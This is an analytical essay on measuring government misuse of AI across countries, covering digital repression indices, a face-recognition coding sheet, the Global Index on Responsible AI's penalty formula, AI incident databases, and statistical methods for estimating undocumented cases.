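The capacity and practice scales run in opposite directions. On capacity, 0 means that the government can shut down nothing and 4 that it can shut down nearly everything, while on practice 0 means that it does so "extremely often" and 4 "never, or almost never". A government that could cut off the whole country but never has would therefore get 4 on both, and averaging the two scores without reversing one would give a meaningless result. The survey has a similar pair for blocking websites.

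Mechkova and colleagues also tell experts to ignore the censorship of child pornography, state secrets and defamation, unless the government uses it as a pretext for censoring political views. A misuse index could likewise tell coders to treat a security operation as genuine unless there is evidence that the authorities used it as a pretext for acting against critics. Coders would still have to judge what counts as a pretext, but they would at least all be looking for the same thing.

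Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, used the survey to build two indices. Their repression index combines six questions about practice: internet shutdowns, website blocking, social media shutdowns, social media censorship, social media monitoring, and the use of state-controlled platforms. Their capacity index combines four questions, about the capacity to shut down the internet, block websites, regulate online content, and maintain cyber security. To check whether the ten answers measure two different things, they ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying quantities behind many correlated answers. One factor was associated mainly with the practice questions, and a weaker one mainly with the capacity questions.

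Dictatorships were only slightly ahead of democracies on capacity but far ahead on repression, which suggests that experts can distinguish ability from conduct, at least to some extent. Eritrea and Tajikistan had more repression than their capacity would suggest, and Frantz and colleagues presume this is because crude methods such as shutdowns require little capacity. They also adjusted for capacity when they estimated whether digital repression reduces protest, which required separate scores for capacity and repression.

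They read too much into the gap between the indices when they write that democracies repress less than their capacity would allow. Each index has its own standardised scale, so a country's position shows only how it compares with other countries. A country that is higher on capacity than on repression ranks higher among countries on capacity, which doesn't mean that its government uses only part of its power. Capacity and repression may also be harder to separate than they look, since the best evidence that a government can shut down the internet is that it has done so.

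Feldstein's index of AI surveillance did not make this distinction, but his work on digital repression does. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein 2026) uses the same four capacity questions but eight practice questions. It drops state-controlled platforms and adds arrests for political content, false information spread by governments, and false information spread by political parties. *Measuring Digital Repression* (Feldstein 2023) defines digital repression as the use of digital technology to deter activities or beliefs that challenge the state. The question about parties fits this definition poorly, because an opposition party that spreads lies about the government would also worsen the country's score.

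An earlier edition of the index also included adoption. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2021 data)* (Feldstein 2022) combined five of the practice questions with social media penetration, the share of people who use social media. Two governments that censored social media equally could therefore get different scores if more people used it in one country than in the other. That makes sense for a measure of how many people feel the effects of censorship, but not for a measure of how governments behave. The published method for the 2024 data does not include this step.

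None of these questions is specific to AI, so a misuse index would need new pairs of questions, such as whether the police can identify faces in a crowd and how often they do this to peaceful protesters.

### Which country a case belongs to

*How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) calls on leading AI companies to curb the misuse of American technology by repressive governments that target people abroad. If the government of country A uses a chatbot made in country B to write threats to an exile in country C, an index could assign the case to any of the three countries.

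If country A's government targets someone living in country B, the case should count as misuse by A, since A's government chose to do it. If the index assigned such cases to the country where the victim lives, countries that take in many exiles would look like centres of repression. Privacy International has a section on spyware used against people from the Gulf who live in the United Kingdom, and a victim-based count would add all of those cases to the British total.

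C's residents still suffer the harm, so the case belongs in a separate record of exposure. The Digital Society Project already asks experts to rate how often a country's government spreads false information abroad and, in a separate question, how often foreign governments spread it in that country. One campaign can therefore affect the scores of two countries, but the two questions measure different things, so an index should not add their scores together.

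It is harder to decide when to assign a case to B, the supplier's country. A chatbot company with millions of customers does not misuse AI merely by having a foreign intelligence service among them, and assigning every such case to B would turn the index into a ranking of AI industries. A supplier should get its own entry only if it breached a standard for suppliers, for example by selling a system for an abusive purpose or by leaving out reasonable safeguards. The EU's definition of a "widespread infringement" distinguishes where the act took place, where the provider and the deployer are based, and where the people harmed live. Coders should record all of these places for each case, even if only one determines the misuse score.

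Often nobody can prove who sent the threats. V-Dem's experts count unofficial agents of a government, and a misuse index should too when there is evidence linking them to that government. Without such evidence, the coder should enter the exposure in C and mark the perpetrator as unknown, rather than guess from the exile's nationality.

### How much AI must have contributed

The AI Act contains two possible thresholds for how much AI must contribute to a harm, and neither suits an index. Its ban on predicting crime applies only when the prediction rests "solely" on profiling or personality traits, so a police force that adds one relevant fact may escape it. Its definition of a serious incident includes harm to which an AI system leads "directly or indirectly", which would cover nearly everything. As more police officers used chatbots to write reports, more wrongful arrests would involve a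 chatbot, and the misuse count would rise even if the police otherwise behaved as before.

A better rule is to count a case if, without AI, the breach would not have happened or would have affected far fewer people. The officer's use of a chatbot does not count, because he would have made the arrest anyway. A government's use of AI to send ten thousand personalised threats counts if its staff could have written only fifty. Spyware that copies the contents of a phone does not count by itself, but an agency's use of AI to search thousands of copied phones for critics of the president does.

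Coders will sometimes have to guess what would have happened without AI. In Glukhin's case, an officer might have recognised him from a photograph, but face recognition makes it much easier to find one man on the Moscow underground within a week. A sensible rule would be to have coders rate AI's role as "essential", "minor" or "unclear", and to count only the "essential" cases.

### A coding sheet for face recognition at a protest

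Each police operation counts as one case, so ten cameras at one march are one case. The sheet below covers two cases. The first is the planned use of live face recognition at British protests on 16 May 2026, coded only from *response to the use of live facial recognition at protests* (2026), a statement that the British privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch published two days earlier. The second is the search for Glukhin, coded from the Strasbourg judgment.

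| Question for the coder | Britain, May 2026 | Moscow, August 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: could the police do this? | Yes | Yes |
| Deployment: did they do it? | Planned, not yet confirmed | Yes, as the court accepted |
| Purpose: what for? | Policing protests; the people sought are unknown | Finding a man who had protested peacefully |
| Legal basis: did a law authorise it? | Disputed | A law existed, but the court strongly doubted its quality |
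| Safeguards: what limited the use? | Unknown | The government pointed to none |
| People affected: how many, and how? | Unknown | One man arrested and fined; number scanned unknown |
| Strength of evidence | One statement by opponents, before the event | Judgment of an international court |
| Result | Undetermined | Misuse |

A case counts as misuse if the evidence shows that the police used the system, that AI was essential to what they did, and that the use failed at least one part of the human-rights test. It counts as proper use only if there is positive evidence that the use passed the test. Every other case is undetermined and must not count as zero in the total. The answers on capability and deployment help to establish what happened but do not add to the misuse score.

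The British case is rightly left undetermined. Big Brother Watch argues that Parliament has never explicitly authorised the technology, but the police might rely on more general powers, so the coder would need their account and a legal assessment of it. The campaigners also warn that scanning will put many people off protesting. They may be right, but they made that prediction before the march, and the coder should record it under "people affected" only once there is evidence that people stayed away. If the police cancelled the operation, there would be no misuse to code.

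Coders also have to decide how much proof to require from the victim. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of face recognition, so Glukhin could hardly have produced a record of it. The Strasbourg court accepted that the police had used it, partly because nobody offered another explanation for how they had found him so quickly. If coders required official records, a government could improve its score by not keeping any.

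Suppose instead that the British police had scanned the same march for a kidnapped child. They had a judge's permission, their watchlist contained only the child and the suspected kidnapper, and they immediately deleted every other face. The coder would give the same answers on capability and deployment as if the police had scanned for government critics, and just as many people might have walked past the cameras. But with good evidence for the purpose, the legal basis and the safeguards, the coder would record proper use.

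## Counting documented cases

The Global Index on Responsible AI, on which Nigeria ranks 38th, comes closest to applying such a coding sheet worldwide. Researchers in 135 countries look for evidence that their government has misused AI, and any they find lowers the country's score. The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa publishes the index. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams et al., 2026) explains the method, and *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2026) presents the results.

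Two public databases also log AI incidents of every kind, and a study of the 2024 elections counted political uses of generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound and video). None of these ranks countries, but the AGILE index already takes points off countries for incidents in one of the databases.

### Seven categories, one case each

Most of the Global Index on Responsible AI measures governance, such as AI laws, training programmes and the work of civil-society groups. A separate indicator covers governments' own use of AI systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It has seven categories:

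- biometric surveillance, such as face recognition in public places
- misuse in criminal justice and law enforcement
- social scoring
- AI-driven cyberattacks
- disinformation or influence operations
- AI weapons, or the use of AI in armed conflict
- discriminatory public services

The categories draw on the EU's AI Act but go further than Article 5, which does not list cyberattacks or cover military use. The annex to the main report combines cyberattacks and disinformation in one category, so a government that engaged in both could be counted as having one case or two, depending on which version of the categories the researchers used.

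A researcher can record at most one case in each category. The government must have used the system between 1 November 2023 and 30 September 2025, and the researcher must provide a public source, in any language, that others can check. A coordinator or regional supervisor then looks for gaps and weak evidence. A second reviewer independently checks the evidence and coding, and can send the questionnaire back several times. Finally, a central team looks for inconsistencies between countries.

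These checks should prevent most false accusations. They do less about missed cases, because a reviewer can't check a story that nobody published.

The standard for what counts as misuse is looser than the rule for evidence. Adams and colleagues write that the test was whether a government had deployed a system in one of the categories, "rather than a qualitative assessment of the negative impacts". Under that test, police who scan a station for a kidnapped child could get the same mark as police who scan it for critics of the president. As worded, the armed conflict category would include a country that uses AI drones against an invader.

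The researchers can't have counted every deployment. Feldstein's index of AI surveillance found facial recognition in 78 countries in 2022, while this index found misuse of any kind in only 35. The researchers either applied a stricter standard than the wording suggests or missed many cases, and probably did both. The totals can't show how much of the difference each explains.

### What the penalty does to a score

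The index first gives each country a raw score out of 100, with 60 per cent based on the government's AI policies, 10 per cent on civil-society engagement, and 30 per cent on background conditions such as the rule of law. It then multiplies the raw score by a number that depends on how many categories contain a case.

| Categories with a case | Multiplier | A raw score of 60 becomes | Countries |
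|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 60.0 | 100 countries |
| 1 | 0.96 | 57.6 | 23 countries, including Japan, Myanmar, Portugal, Saudi Arabia and Uruguay |
| 2 | 0.93 | 55.8 | Brazil, France, Germany, Greece, India, Ukraine, United Kingdom, United States |
| 3 | 0.91 | 54.6 | Belarus, Israel |
| 4 or more | 0.90 | 54.0 | China, Netherlands |

The last column gives each country's multiplier, calculated from the published scores. The multiplier is the country's final score divided by its raw score, which is the average of its scores in five areas.

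Take a country with a raw score of 60 and cases in four categories. Its final score is 54. It can get back to 60 by improving its AI policies:

raw score needed = 60 ÷ 0.90 = 66.7

rise needed on the AI Policy pillar = (66.7 − 60) ÷ 0.6 = 11.1 points

Eleven points is not much. The pillar covers 17 topics, each marked out of 22, and a government gets 2 marks for each initiative on a topic, up to a maximum of 6. One more initiative on every topic would add 9.1 points to the pillar and recover 4.9 of the 6 points lost. Training courses and workshops are among the most common ways governments carry out their AI policies. A government that scanned crowds, scored its citizens, hacked its neighbours and spread disinformation could therefore recover most of the loss by running one more workshop on each topic.

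Adeleke and colleagues write in their summary that the penalty ensures that better performance elsewhere does not offset such failures. In their technical annex, they write, more accurately, that better performance does not "fully" offset them. A country with a penalty will always score below an otherwise identical country without one, but it can easily score above a country with a clean record and fewer policies. The index's robustness checks vary the weights and the averaging method but not the multipliers.

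The deduction also shrinks with each further category of abuse. The first takes 4 per cent off the raw score, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1, while a fifth would take off nothing. It's hard to see why a government's fourth kind of abuse should matter a quarter as much as its first. A possible defence is that shrinking the deductions limits how much a country can lose merely because its journalists are good at uncovering abuse.

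The formula does not account for scale or severity. One city's cameras and a nationwide network each count as one case of biometric surveillance. Uruguay and Myanmar each have a case in one category, so they have the same multiplier. Uruguay loses 2.4 points and Myanmar 0.5, because the penalty is a percentage of the raw score and Myanmar's raw score was only about 12.

The Netherlands loses 7.7 points, the most of any country. If no country were penalized, it would rank first instead of fifth. China has cases in the same number of categories but loses 4.8 points and still ranks 42nd of 135. Adams and colleagues concede that their method may not capture the scale or severity of misuse, and that a country engaged in serious violations can still score relatively well.

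### Which countries have a recorded case

More than half of the misuse the researchers found involved mass biometric surveillance. This may be partly because surveillance is easier to see than other misuse. Police cameras are visible in the street, and the companies that supply them often advertise it, whereas a government that uses AI to hack computers will try to hide it.

The list of 35 includes Uruguay, Portugal and Japan but not Turkmenistan, Azerbaijan or Egypt, which researchers also assessed. Turkmenistan may have too little AI to misuse much of it, but its absence from the list is not good evidence that its government behaves better than Uruguay's.

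Of the 30 highest-ranked countries in the index, 14 have at least one recorded case, compared with 4 of the 30 lowest-ranked. In Europe, 10 of 32 countries have one, and in Africa 3 of 39. Some of this difference must come from adoption, since a government can't misuse systems it doesn't have, but detection surely contributes too. According to Adams and colleagues, only 18 per cent of countries have a policy requiring the government to disclose its algorithmic systems. The figure is 31 per cent in Europe and zero in Africa.

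The Netherlands illustrates the problem. Adams and colleagues praise it as one of three notable examples of disclosure because it has a public register of government algorithms and a law that gives people access to information about automated decisions. It is also tied with China for the most categories of misuse. The Dutch government may misuse AI in as many different ways as the Chinese government does, though presumably less often, but its misuse is certainly much easier to detect.

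The method does find some cases in closed countries. The researchers recorded three categories of misuse in Belarus, which Feldstein's team had left out of his index for lack of evidence. Using people who know the local language and institutions probably helps, but it also restricts coverage, since the centre could include only countries where it found suitable researchers. Russia and Iran are missing, so the Moscow police's use of cameras, for example, cannot lower any country's score.

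Countries without a recorded case keep their full score. A label such as "no case found", with a note of how much public information the researchers had, would show readers that the absence of recorded cases is weaker evidence of low misuse in Turkmenistan than in Norway, because less information is public in Turkmenistan.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that countries with weak civil society or limited access to information may have unreported cases, while more transparent countries may be "victims of detection bias". They keep the indicator because they think that governments have a duty not to harm people with AI and that an index of responsible AI has to cover that duty. They also hope to encourage more investigation and want researchers to use the data to study how the documentation of misuse relates to democratic freedom.

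The first reason is a good one for collecting the cases but a weaker one for subtracting them from a score, because the subtraction mostly penalizes countries where people can report misuse. The third reason strengthens this objection. If the number of documented cases depends on democratic freedom, as they suspect, some countries lose points partly for being free.

They also argue that the diversity of the 35 countries shows that collecting such data is feasible. It shows that researchers can find some misuse in many kinds of country, but not that they find a similar share of each country's misuse, which a comparison requires.

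### How the limit of one case changes the bias

Counting at most one case per category discards information about scale, but it also makes the count less sensitive to reporting. The imaginary country X had 20 misuses, each with a 50 per cent chance of detection, and Y had 40, each with a 10 per cent chance, so a raw count made Y look better. If all the misuses fell in one category and the index counted at most one per country, the two counts could differ by no more than one.

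chance of at least one report in X = 1 − 0.5²⁰ ≈ 100%

chance of at least one report in Y = 1 − 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 98.5%

Both countries almost certainly end up with one recorded case. This is an improvement, because Y no longer looks better than X, but the two now look equal even though Y has twice as many misuses.

The limit helps much less when misuse is rare. If X had only 2 misuses and Y had 4, the chance of at least one report would be 75 per cent in X and 34 per cent in Y, so the more open country would again be more likely to lose points. The calculation also assumes that each misuse has an independent chance of being reported. That is too optimistic for a dictatorship, because a censor who keeps one case out of the newspapers will probably keep out the others.

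### Two databases of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of "harms or near harms" from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, and the database files reports of the same incident under one number. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a regular review of new entries, lists 148 incidents added from May through July 2026. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of that period. The three previous roundups covered 101, 108 and 109 incidents, so the quarterly count rose by almost half in nine months.

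That may reflect a growing problem, but it also reflects what Atherton chose to read. Fifteen of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Fourteen of those are among the 25 incidents he grouped as political and civic influence operations. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election, then searched back through the local press for incidents that foreign media had ignored. A ranking based on this batch would make Kosovo one of the world's centres of political AI misuse because one editor searched its press for cases.

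Atherton says that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs in a country. But when he searched Balkan news and fact-checking services the previous quarter for incidents the database had missed, he found that many of the gaps were in media outside the English-speaking world. This is one reason to distrust the large American share in AGILE's incident figures.

New entries can also describe old events. One incident added this summer is the wrongful arrest of a woman in 2021, after a face-recognition lead from police in Maryland. An index that used the date of entry would count the arrest in the wrong year.

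The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is about twelve times as large, with roughly 19,050 records in mid-November 2026. Software gathers news articles, groups those about the same event, and generates a summary and an explanation of why the event qualifies. The monitor classifies events that have led to harm as "incidents" and those that plausibly could as "hazards".

The monitor's eight records for 14 November 2026 give an idea of the contents:

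| Country in the record | Event | Misuse of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Networks of AI bots posted political comments under politicians' posts | Probably, by an unknown actor |
| Italy | Regulators fined Meta for using AI on people's private photos without proper consent | Yes, by a foreign company |
| Greece | Fraudsters imitated a daughter's voice to rob her parents, without success | Yes |
| South Korea | People used smart glasses to cheat in exams and film others secretly | Partly |
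| Taiwan | Google's Gemini failed to carry out voice commands on phones | No |
| China | AI projects depended on American chips | No |
| United States | A maker of military robots failed to pay its staff | No |
| Switzerland | Diplomats met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons | No |

About half of these records have nothing to do with misuse, and none is clearly a government's misuse of AI against its own people. Switzerland has a record because it hosted a meeting. Italy has one because it caught an American company breaking Italian privacy rules, which is evidence of enforcement more than of Italian misconduct. The country in a record is often where something happened or caused concern, so it can't be used to identify the country responsible.

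Neither collection separates deliberate misuse from failure. In Atherton's latest batch, 64 incidents are in his groups for fraud, political influence and sexual imagery, and most of these incidents involve people using AI to deceive or abuse others. Another 37 involve self-driving cars, robots and errors in documents such as legal filings, and are mostly failures. Only eight are in the group for public-sector power and civil rights, and one of those involves Discord, a chat company that wrongly banned more than 8,000 users.

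The OECD's record of the Italian bots shows that a single case can involve both misuse and malfunction. After someone upgraded the AI models behind the network, the bots began to post refusals instead of propaganda, which exposed the operation. The monitor's automatic explanation attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction and use". A misuse index would count the propaganda as the misuse, since the malfunction only revealed it.

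The two collections are also inconsistent about what counts as one case. Combining articles about the same event removes obvious duplicates, but someone still has to decide how much a single event covers. In the AI Incident Database, one entry, *Manipulated Media via AI Disinformation and Deepfakes in 2024 Elections Erode Trust*, gathers reports from more than 50 countries, while the fake videos in Kosovo have more than a dozen entries. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Undermine Election Integrity Worldwide* (2024) is a single record covering the United States, the United Kingdom, India and South Africa. A country index could count it as a quarter of an incident for each country or as a full incident for each, which would turn one record into four.

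Trends also depend on the measure chosen. The OECD notes that media coverage of AI incidents seems to be growing but has fallen as a share of all news about AI. A publisher could report that the problem is getting worse or better, depending on which series it used.

Both databases are still useful to an index as sources of leads. A coder who finds the Maryland arrest there can look up the court papers and judge the purpose, legal basis and safeguards. The number of entries for a country shouldn't go into its score.

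### Generative AI in the 2024 elections

Elections suit this kind of counting better because researchers know in advance when and where to look. *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a global scientific organisation, covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. It reports 215 incidents. Four-fifths of the countries had at least one, according to the panel's abstract, reproduced on the blog Hodges' Model (2025).

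The other ten countries had no documented cases. A zero here is stronger evidence of absence than a zero in an incident database, because someone looked for cases in each country. The count still depends on what the media reported, and it covers only competitive elections, which excludes countries where the government fixes the result beforehand.

The headline figures do not separate harmful from ordinary use. According to its press release (IPIE, 2025), the panel aimed to record all reported political uses of generative AI, from deepfakes to precise targeting of voters. A party that openly uses a chatbot to adapt its leaflets to different districts would therefore count toward the same total as someone who fakes a candidate's voice. The 215 incidents show how widely campaigners have adopted the technology, and an unknown share of them are misuse.

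Readers can easily miss this. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, from the civil-society alliance CIVICUS, says the same study found "just 215 instances of AI-generated deepfake electoral disinformation". CIVICUS meant to reassure, but it misreports a count of AI uses as a count of abuses. A ranking that made the same mistake would penalize a country for every campaign that used AI legally.

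To turn the 215 incidents into a misuse indicator, coders would have to recheck each one to determine who made the material, whether it deceived voters, and whether it broke electoral law or another stated standard.

Even then, the count would not measure harm to democracy. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that people overestimated how much generative AI would influence election outcomes, and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed it in 2024. A faked recording of a candidate belongs in the count because somebody broke the rules, even if it changed no votes. A country with thirty such recordings may still have had a sound election.

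## Estimating the cases that nobody documents

Coders can check only the cases that somebody made public. As the example of countries X and Y showed, reports per deployment measure only the misuse rate multiplied by the probability of detection. Another twenty years of reports from the same newspapers would make the estimate of that product more precise, but it wouldn't separate the two factors. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Solving it requires a different kind of information, such as outside evidence about detection or a second source independent of the first.

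### Better information and worse scores

Human-rights researchers have argued about this problem for decades. Many of their statistical studies rely on two sets of country scores. The Political Terror Scale runs from 1 (the rule of law prevails) to 5 (terror extends to the whole population), and the Cingranelli-Richards index (CIRI) runs from 0 to 8, where 8 is best. Coders produce both by scoring the annual country reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department.

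Clark and Sikkink (2010), in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data*, warn that the people writing those reports had much more information in later years. Amnesty had 40 staff in 1976 and 150 in 1981. The State Department had one person responsible for human rights in the early 1970s, and more than 100 in its human-rights bureau by the end of the Clinton administration. More monitors find more abuse, so a country can look worse just because information about it has improved.

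Brazil seems to be an example. Its average on the Political Terror Scale was 3 in the 1970s and 1980s, when the army mostly ruled, and about 4 in the 1990s and 2000s, when the country was a democracy. Yet a Brazilian government commission found that the state's killing of political opponents was at its worst from 1971 to 1974, and found no cases after 1985. Meanwhile, Amnesty had begun to report on police who killed criminal suspects, and on rural murders that the authorities failed to investigate. Clark and Sikkink think it quite possible that the police were also very violent in the 1970s, but that nobody was documenting it.

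Clark and Sikkink also tested whether longer reports go with worse scores. To allow for real differences in abuse, they adjusted for the score based on the other organisation's report and for the previous year's score. Each extra 100 words from Amnesty went with a score worse by slightly under a hundredth of the scale. At that rate, doubling an average Latin American entry of about 1,170 words would worsen the score by roughly a tenth of the scale. The effect of the State Department's word count was much smaller, and for CIRI it was not statistically significant. They admit that the adjustment is imperfect, because a longer report may describe real abuses that the other organisation missed. The published version (Clark and Sikkink 2013) advises extra caution in using such scores to judge whether human rights have improved.

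### The dispute over a changing standard

Fariss (2014) argues in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* that monitors now look harder for abuse, look in more places and classify more acts as abuse, and that this stricter standard has hidden a real improvement in respect for human rights. In the State Department's reports on Guatemala, the section on torture grew from 329 words in 1981 to 3,669 in 2001. CIRI's coders recorded frequent torture in both years, but they had more than ten times as much text to go on in 2001.

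Fariss's remedy is a measurement model, which estimates a country's unobserved respect for human rights from 13 imperfect indicators. (Index makers use similar models to reconcile expert ratings.) For an indicator of torture, the model works like this:

chance of the code "frequent torture" = F(α − βθ)

θ is the country's true respect for rights, and β is how strongly the indicator responds to it. The threshold α reflects the monitors' standard, and a higher α means they report frequent torture more readily. The logistic function F converts any number into a probability. If β is 1 and both α and θ are 0, the chance that monitors report frequent torture is 50 per cent. If θ then rises to 1 because the police torture less, the chance falls to 27 per cent. But if α also rises to 1, the chance returns to 50 per cent, and the scores no longer show the improvement.

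The reports alone can't show whether governments improved or monitors became more lenient, because adding 1 to every country's θ and β to every threshold leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fariss therefore lets the thresholds change over time for the eight indicators from annual human-rights reports, but holds them fixed for five records of extreme events such as genocide and political executions. He trusts those records more because mass killing is easier to identify than torture, and because researchers revise them when new evidence appears. In the resulting estimates, respect for human rights improves over time. It is also positively associated with ratifying the UN Convention Against Torture, contrary to earlier research.

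Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, replaced all the indicators of lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, reran Fariss's model, and got an identical improving trend. When they relaxed his assumptions so that every indicator could have a similar effect on the scores, they found no improvement. The two creators of CIRI, Cingranelli and David Richards, both have a stake in this, and Richards had already published an article called "The Myth of Information Effects in Human Rights Data". Still, the test with random numbers is hard to dismiss, because a trend that stays the same when noise replaces the torture data is not evidence about torture.

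However, their alternative doesn't prove that governments failed to improve, because it gives more weight to the reports whose standards are in dispute. The argument remains unsettled. Monitors probably did become stricter about torture and political imprisonment, but a decline in mass killing is weak evidence of what happens in police stations.

An anchor would be even harder to find for a misuse index. Live face recognition at large protests is fairly easy to notice, but a fall in its use would be weak evidence about whether governments were using AI to threaten exiles. Any team that fits such a model should at least repeat the random-number test on its own indicators and tell readers which ones most affect the result.

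### Estimating detection from openness

A simpler remedy is to estimate each country's probability of detection from its press freedom, civil society and disclosure rules, and then divide its reported cases by that probability. But nobody knows how much a given amount of openness improves detection.

Take the imaginary countries X and Y again, with 10 and 4 reported misuses. Suppose that X scores 80 out of 100 for openness and Y scores 20, and that the team somehow knows that half of X's misuse comes to light, so that X has 20 misuses. For Y, the team might use this formula:

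detection in Y = 50% × (20 ÷ 80)ᵏ

The number k sets how strongly openness matters, and the team has to choose it.

| Assumed effect of openness | Detection in Y | Estimated misuses in Y |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 50% | 8 |
| Weak (k = ½) | 25% | 16 |
| Proportional (k = 1) | 12.5% | 32 |
| Strong (k = 2) | 3.1% | 128 |

Y has less misuse than X in the first two rows and more in the last two, although the reports and openness scores are the same throughout. However, Y has only 200 deployments to X's 1,000, so its misuse rate is higher than X's 2 per cent in every row, though it ranges from 4 to 64 per cent. A publisher using this approach should print the whole table, not just the row it prefers.

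The approach also makes the misuse score partly a measure of press freedom. A country that restricts its press would get a high estimate from a handful of reports, and its government could fairly object that the score was based on an assumption of guilt. Researchers couldn't use the scores to study whether a free press reduces misuse, because the formula itself raises estimates for countries where the press is less free.

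Openness may not be a good guide to detection. Clark and Sikkink point out that human-rights information tends to be most plentiful in highly repressive countries that still tolerate groups who document abuses, while the most repressive governments may eliminate the monitors. Detection therefore depends partly on the abuse itself. Countries can also adopt disclosure rules without implementing them. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation for only 55 per cent of active AI governance frameworks, so an index's compilers should check whether officials publish anything before crediting a country with a disclosure rule.

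The best evidence on detection comes from places where investigators later establish much more of what happened. Guatemala's truth commission concluded that as many as 200,000 people had died, but it registered just under 30,000 individual killings and disappearances. If the larger figure is right, even a UN-sponsored inquiry with access to witnesses documented only about 15 per cent of the deaths. For AI, an auditor could examine a police force's face-recognition logs and calculate what share of the improper searches the press had reported. A few such audits in different kinds of countries would be a better basis for k than guesswork.

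### Recorded incidents as "risk visibility"

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses entries in the AI Incident Database to measure "risk visibility", meaning whether failures become public, rather than how many occur. Niu theorises that a highly digitised administration can absorb failures internally, so fewer of them become public controversies.

The study covers ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The main outcome is whether the database has at least one incident for a country in a given year. Niu compares this with the country's score from the year before for online public services in a UN index. The analysis uses changes within each country and allows for a common trend over time.

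Better online services were associated with a lower chance of any recorded incident. A rise of 0.1 in the UN score, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in that chance. The estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error half its size, and is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The result was significant at the 5 per cent level in a second model, but that model could use only six countries because the other four had incidents either every year or never. Niu found no relationship between online services and the number of incidents per million people. Niu describes that number as conditional on an incident having come to light, but the regression has the same 80 observations as the main model, so it apparently includes the years with no incidents.

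With so few countries, the result is suggestive at best, and Niu presents it as a "plausibility probe". Digital public services should mainly affect the visibility of government failures, yet few of the database's recent incidents were in its group for public-sector power. It isn't obvious how better digital services would reduce press coverage of a self-driving car crash, for example. The database also counts AI failures in general, so the study doesn't measure the visibility of misuse in particular.

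Niu is right, though, that a state that fixes its failures and a state that conceals them can leave the same public record. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically raised debts against welfare recipients, did harm for a long time with little public attention. So did the Dutch tax authority's algorithm for finding fraud in childcare benefits. Both countries score very highly for digital government. If Niu's result holds up, treating administrative capacity as a sign of good detection would adjust some scores in the wrong direction.

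### Comparing overlapping sources

Comparing two sources can help estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose the press reports 30 misuses in a country, rights groups report 20, and 10 cases are on both lists. That makes 40 known cases. The rights groups found one third of the press's cases. If they also found one third of all the cases in the country, the total is 60, and both sources missed 20.

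estimated total = (30 × 20) ÷ 10 = 60

By this estimate, 20 cases remain undocumented. The method avoids the identification problem by using the overlap between the two sources to estimate the share of cases each one detects, which is one half for the press and one third for the rights groups.

The two-list estimate works only if a case on one list is no more likely than any other case to be on the second. This is often false, because rights groups read newspapers. Suppose the true total is 60, the press lists 30 cases, and rights groups list 20, 10 of which are also on the press list. If the groups copy five more cases from the press that they would not have found themselves, their list grows to 25 and the overlap to 15, so the estimate falls from 60 to (30 × 25) ÷ 15 = 50. If they copied every press case, their list would have 40 cases and the overlap would be 30. The estimate would then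 be 40, which would mean that there were no hidden cases.

Human-rights sources are linked in this way. Amnesty and the State Department both draw on local rights groups, and Fariss describes how those groups' findings reach the State Department partly through Amnesty. The two big AI incident databases both rely heavily on news reports, so an estimate based on their overlap would tend to be too low. Court records and complaints to a privacy regulator would make a better pair. Victim surveys would be better still as a second source, since they don't depend on press coverage. With a third list, a team can look for copying by checking whether the other two overlap on that list's cases more than chance would suggest.

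Censorship also biases the estimate downward. If Y's government makes 30 of the country's 40 misuses impossible to report, even a flawless comparison of sources would give an estimate of 10, because the other 30 appear on neither list and don't affect the overlap. The method is therefore likely to do worst in closed countries, where it is most needed.

Small numbers are another problem. If coders fail to notice that two reports describe the same police operation, the overlap in the example drops from 10 to 9 and the estimate rises from 60 to 67. With no overlap, the formula cannot produce an estimate. The list of 35 countries with recorded government misuse has at most one case per category for each country, which is far too few for this method.

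### Searching every country equally hard

The probability of detection has two parts, which are worth separating:

detection = chance that a misuse leaves a public trace × chance that the researcher finds it

An index team can't do much about whether cases of misuse get documented, but it controls how hard it searches for the ones that are. If it searches some countries harder than others, it adds a bias of its own.

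Existing human-rights sources have paid more attention to some countries than to others. Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005) tested whether the volume of background reports and press releases Amnesty published on 148 countries between 1986 and 2000 depended on state power, foreign aid and media prominence as well as on abuse. According to Clark and Sikkink, Ron and his colleagues found some strategic targeting by Amnesty. That is reasonable for campaigners, who want to put pressure where it will work, but it makes their output a poor basis for comparing countries. Clark and Sikkink expect the problem to be smaller in Amnesty's annual reports, which cover each country in a similar format.

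To put equal effort into each country, researchers should carry out the same kinds of search everywhere rather than spend the same number of hours. Forty hours might cover most of what the Uruguayan press has written about police cameras, but only a small part of the coverage in India, which has far more newspapers in many more languages. The searches should cover national and local media in the main languages, court judgments, procurement records and regulators' decisions, and include interviews with a fixed number of lawyers and journalists. The researcher should log the hours spent, the search terms, any sources that were unavailable, and how many information requests the authorities answered.

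Researchers can also use the log to decide when to stop searching. If they found five new cases in the last ten hours, there are probably more to find, but if they found none, spending more time on the same sources is unlikely to help.

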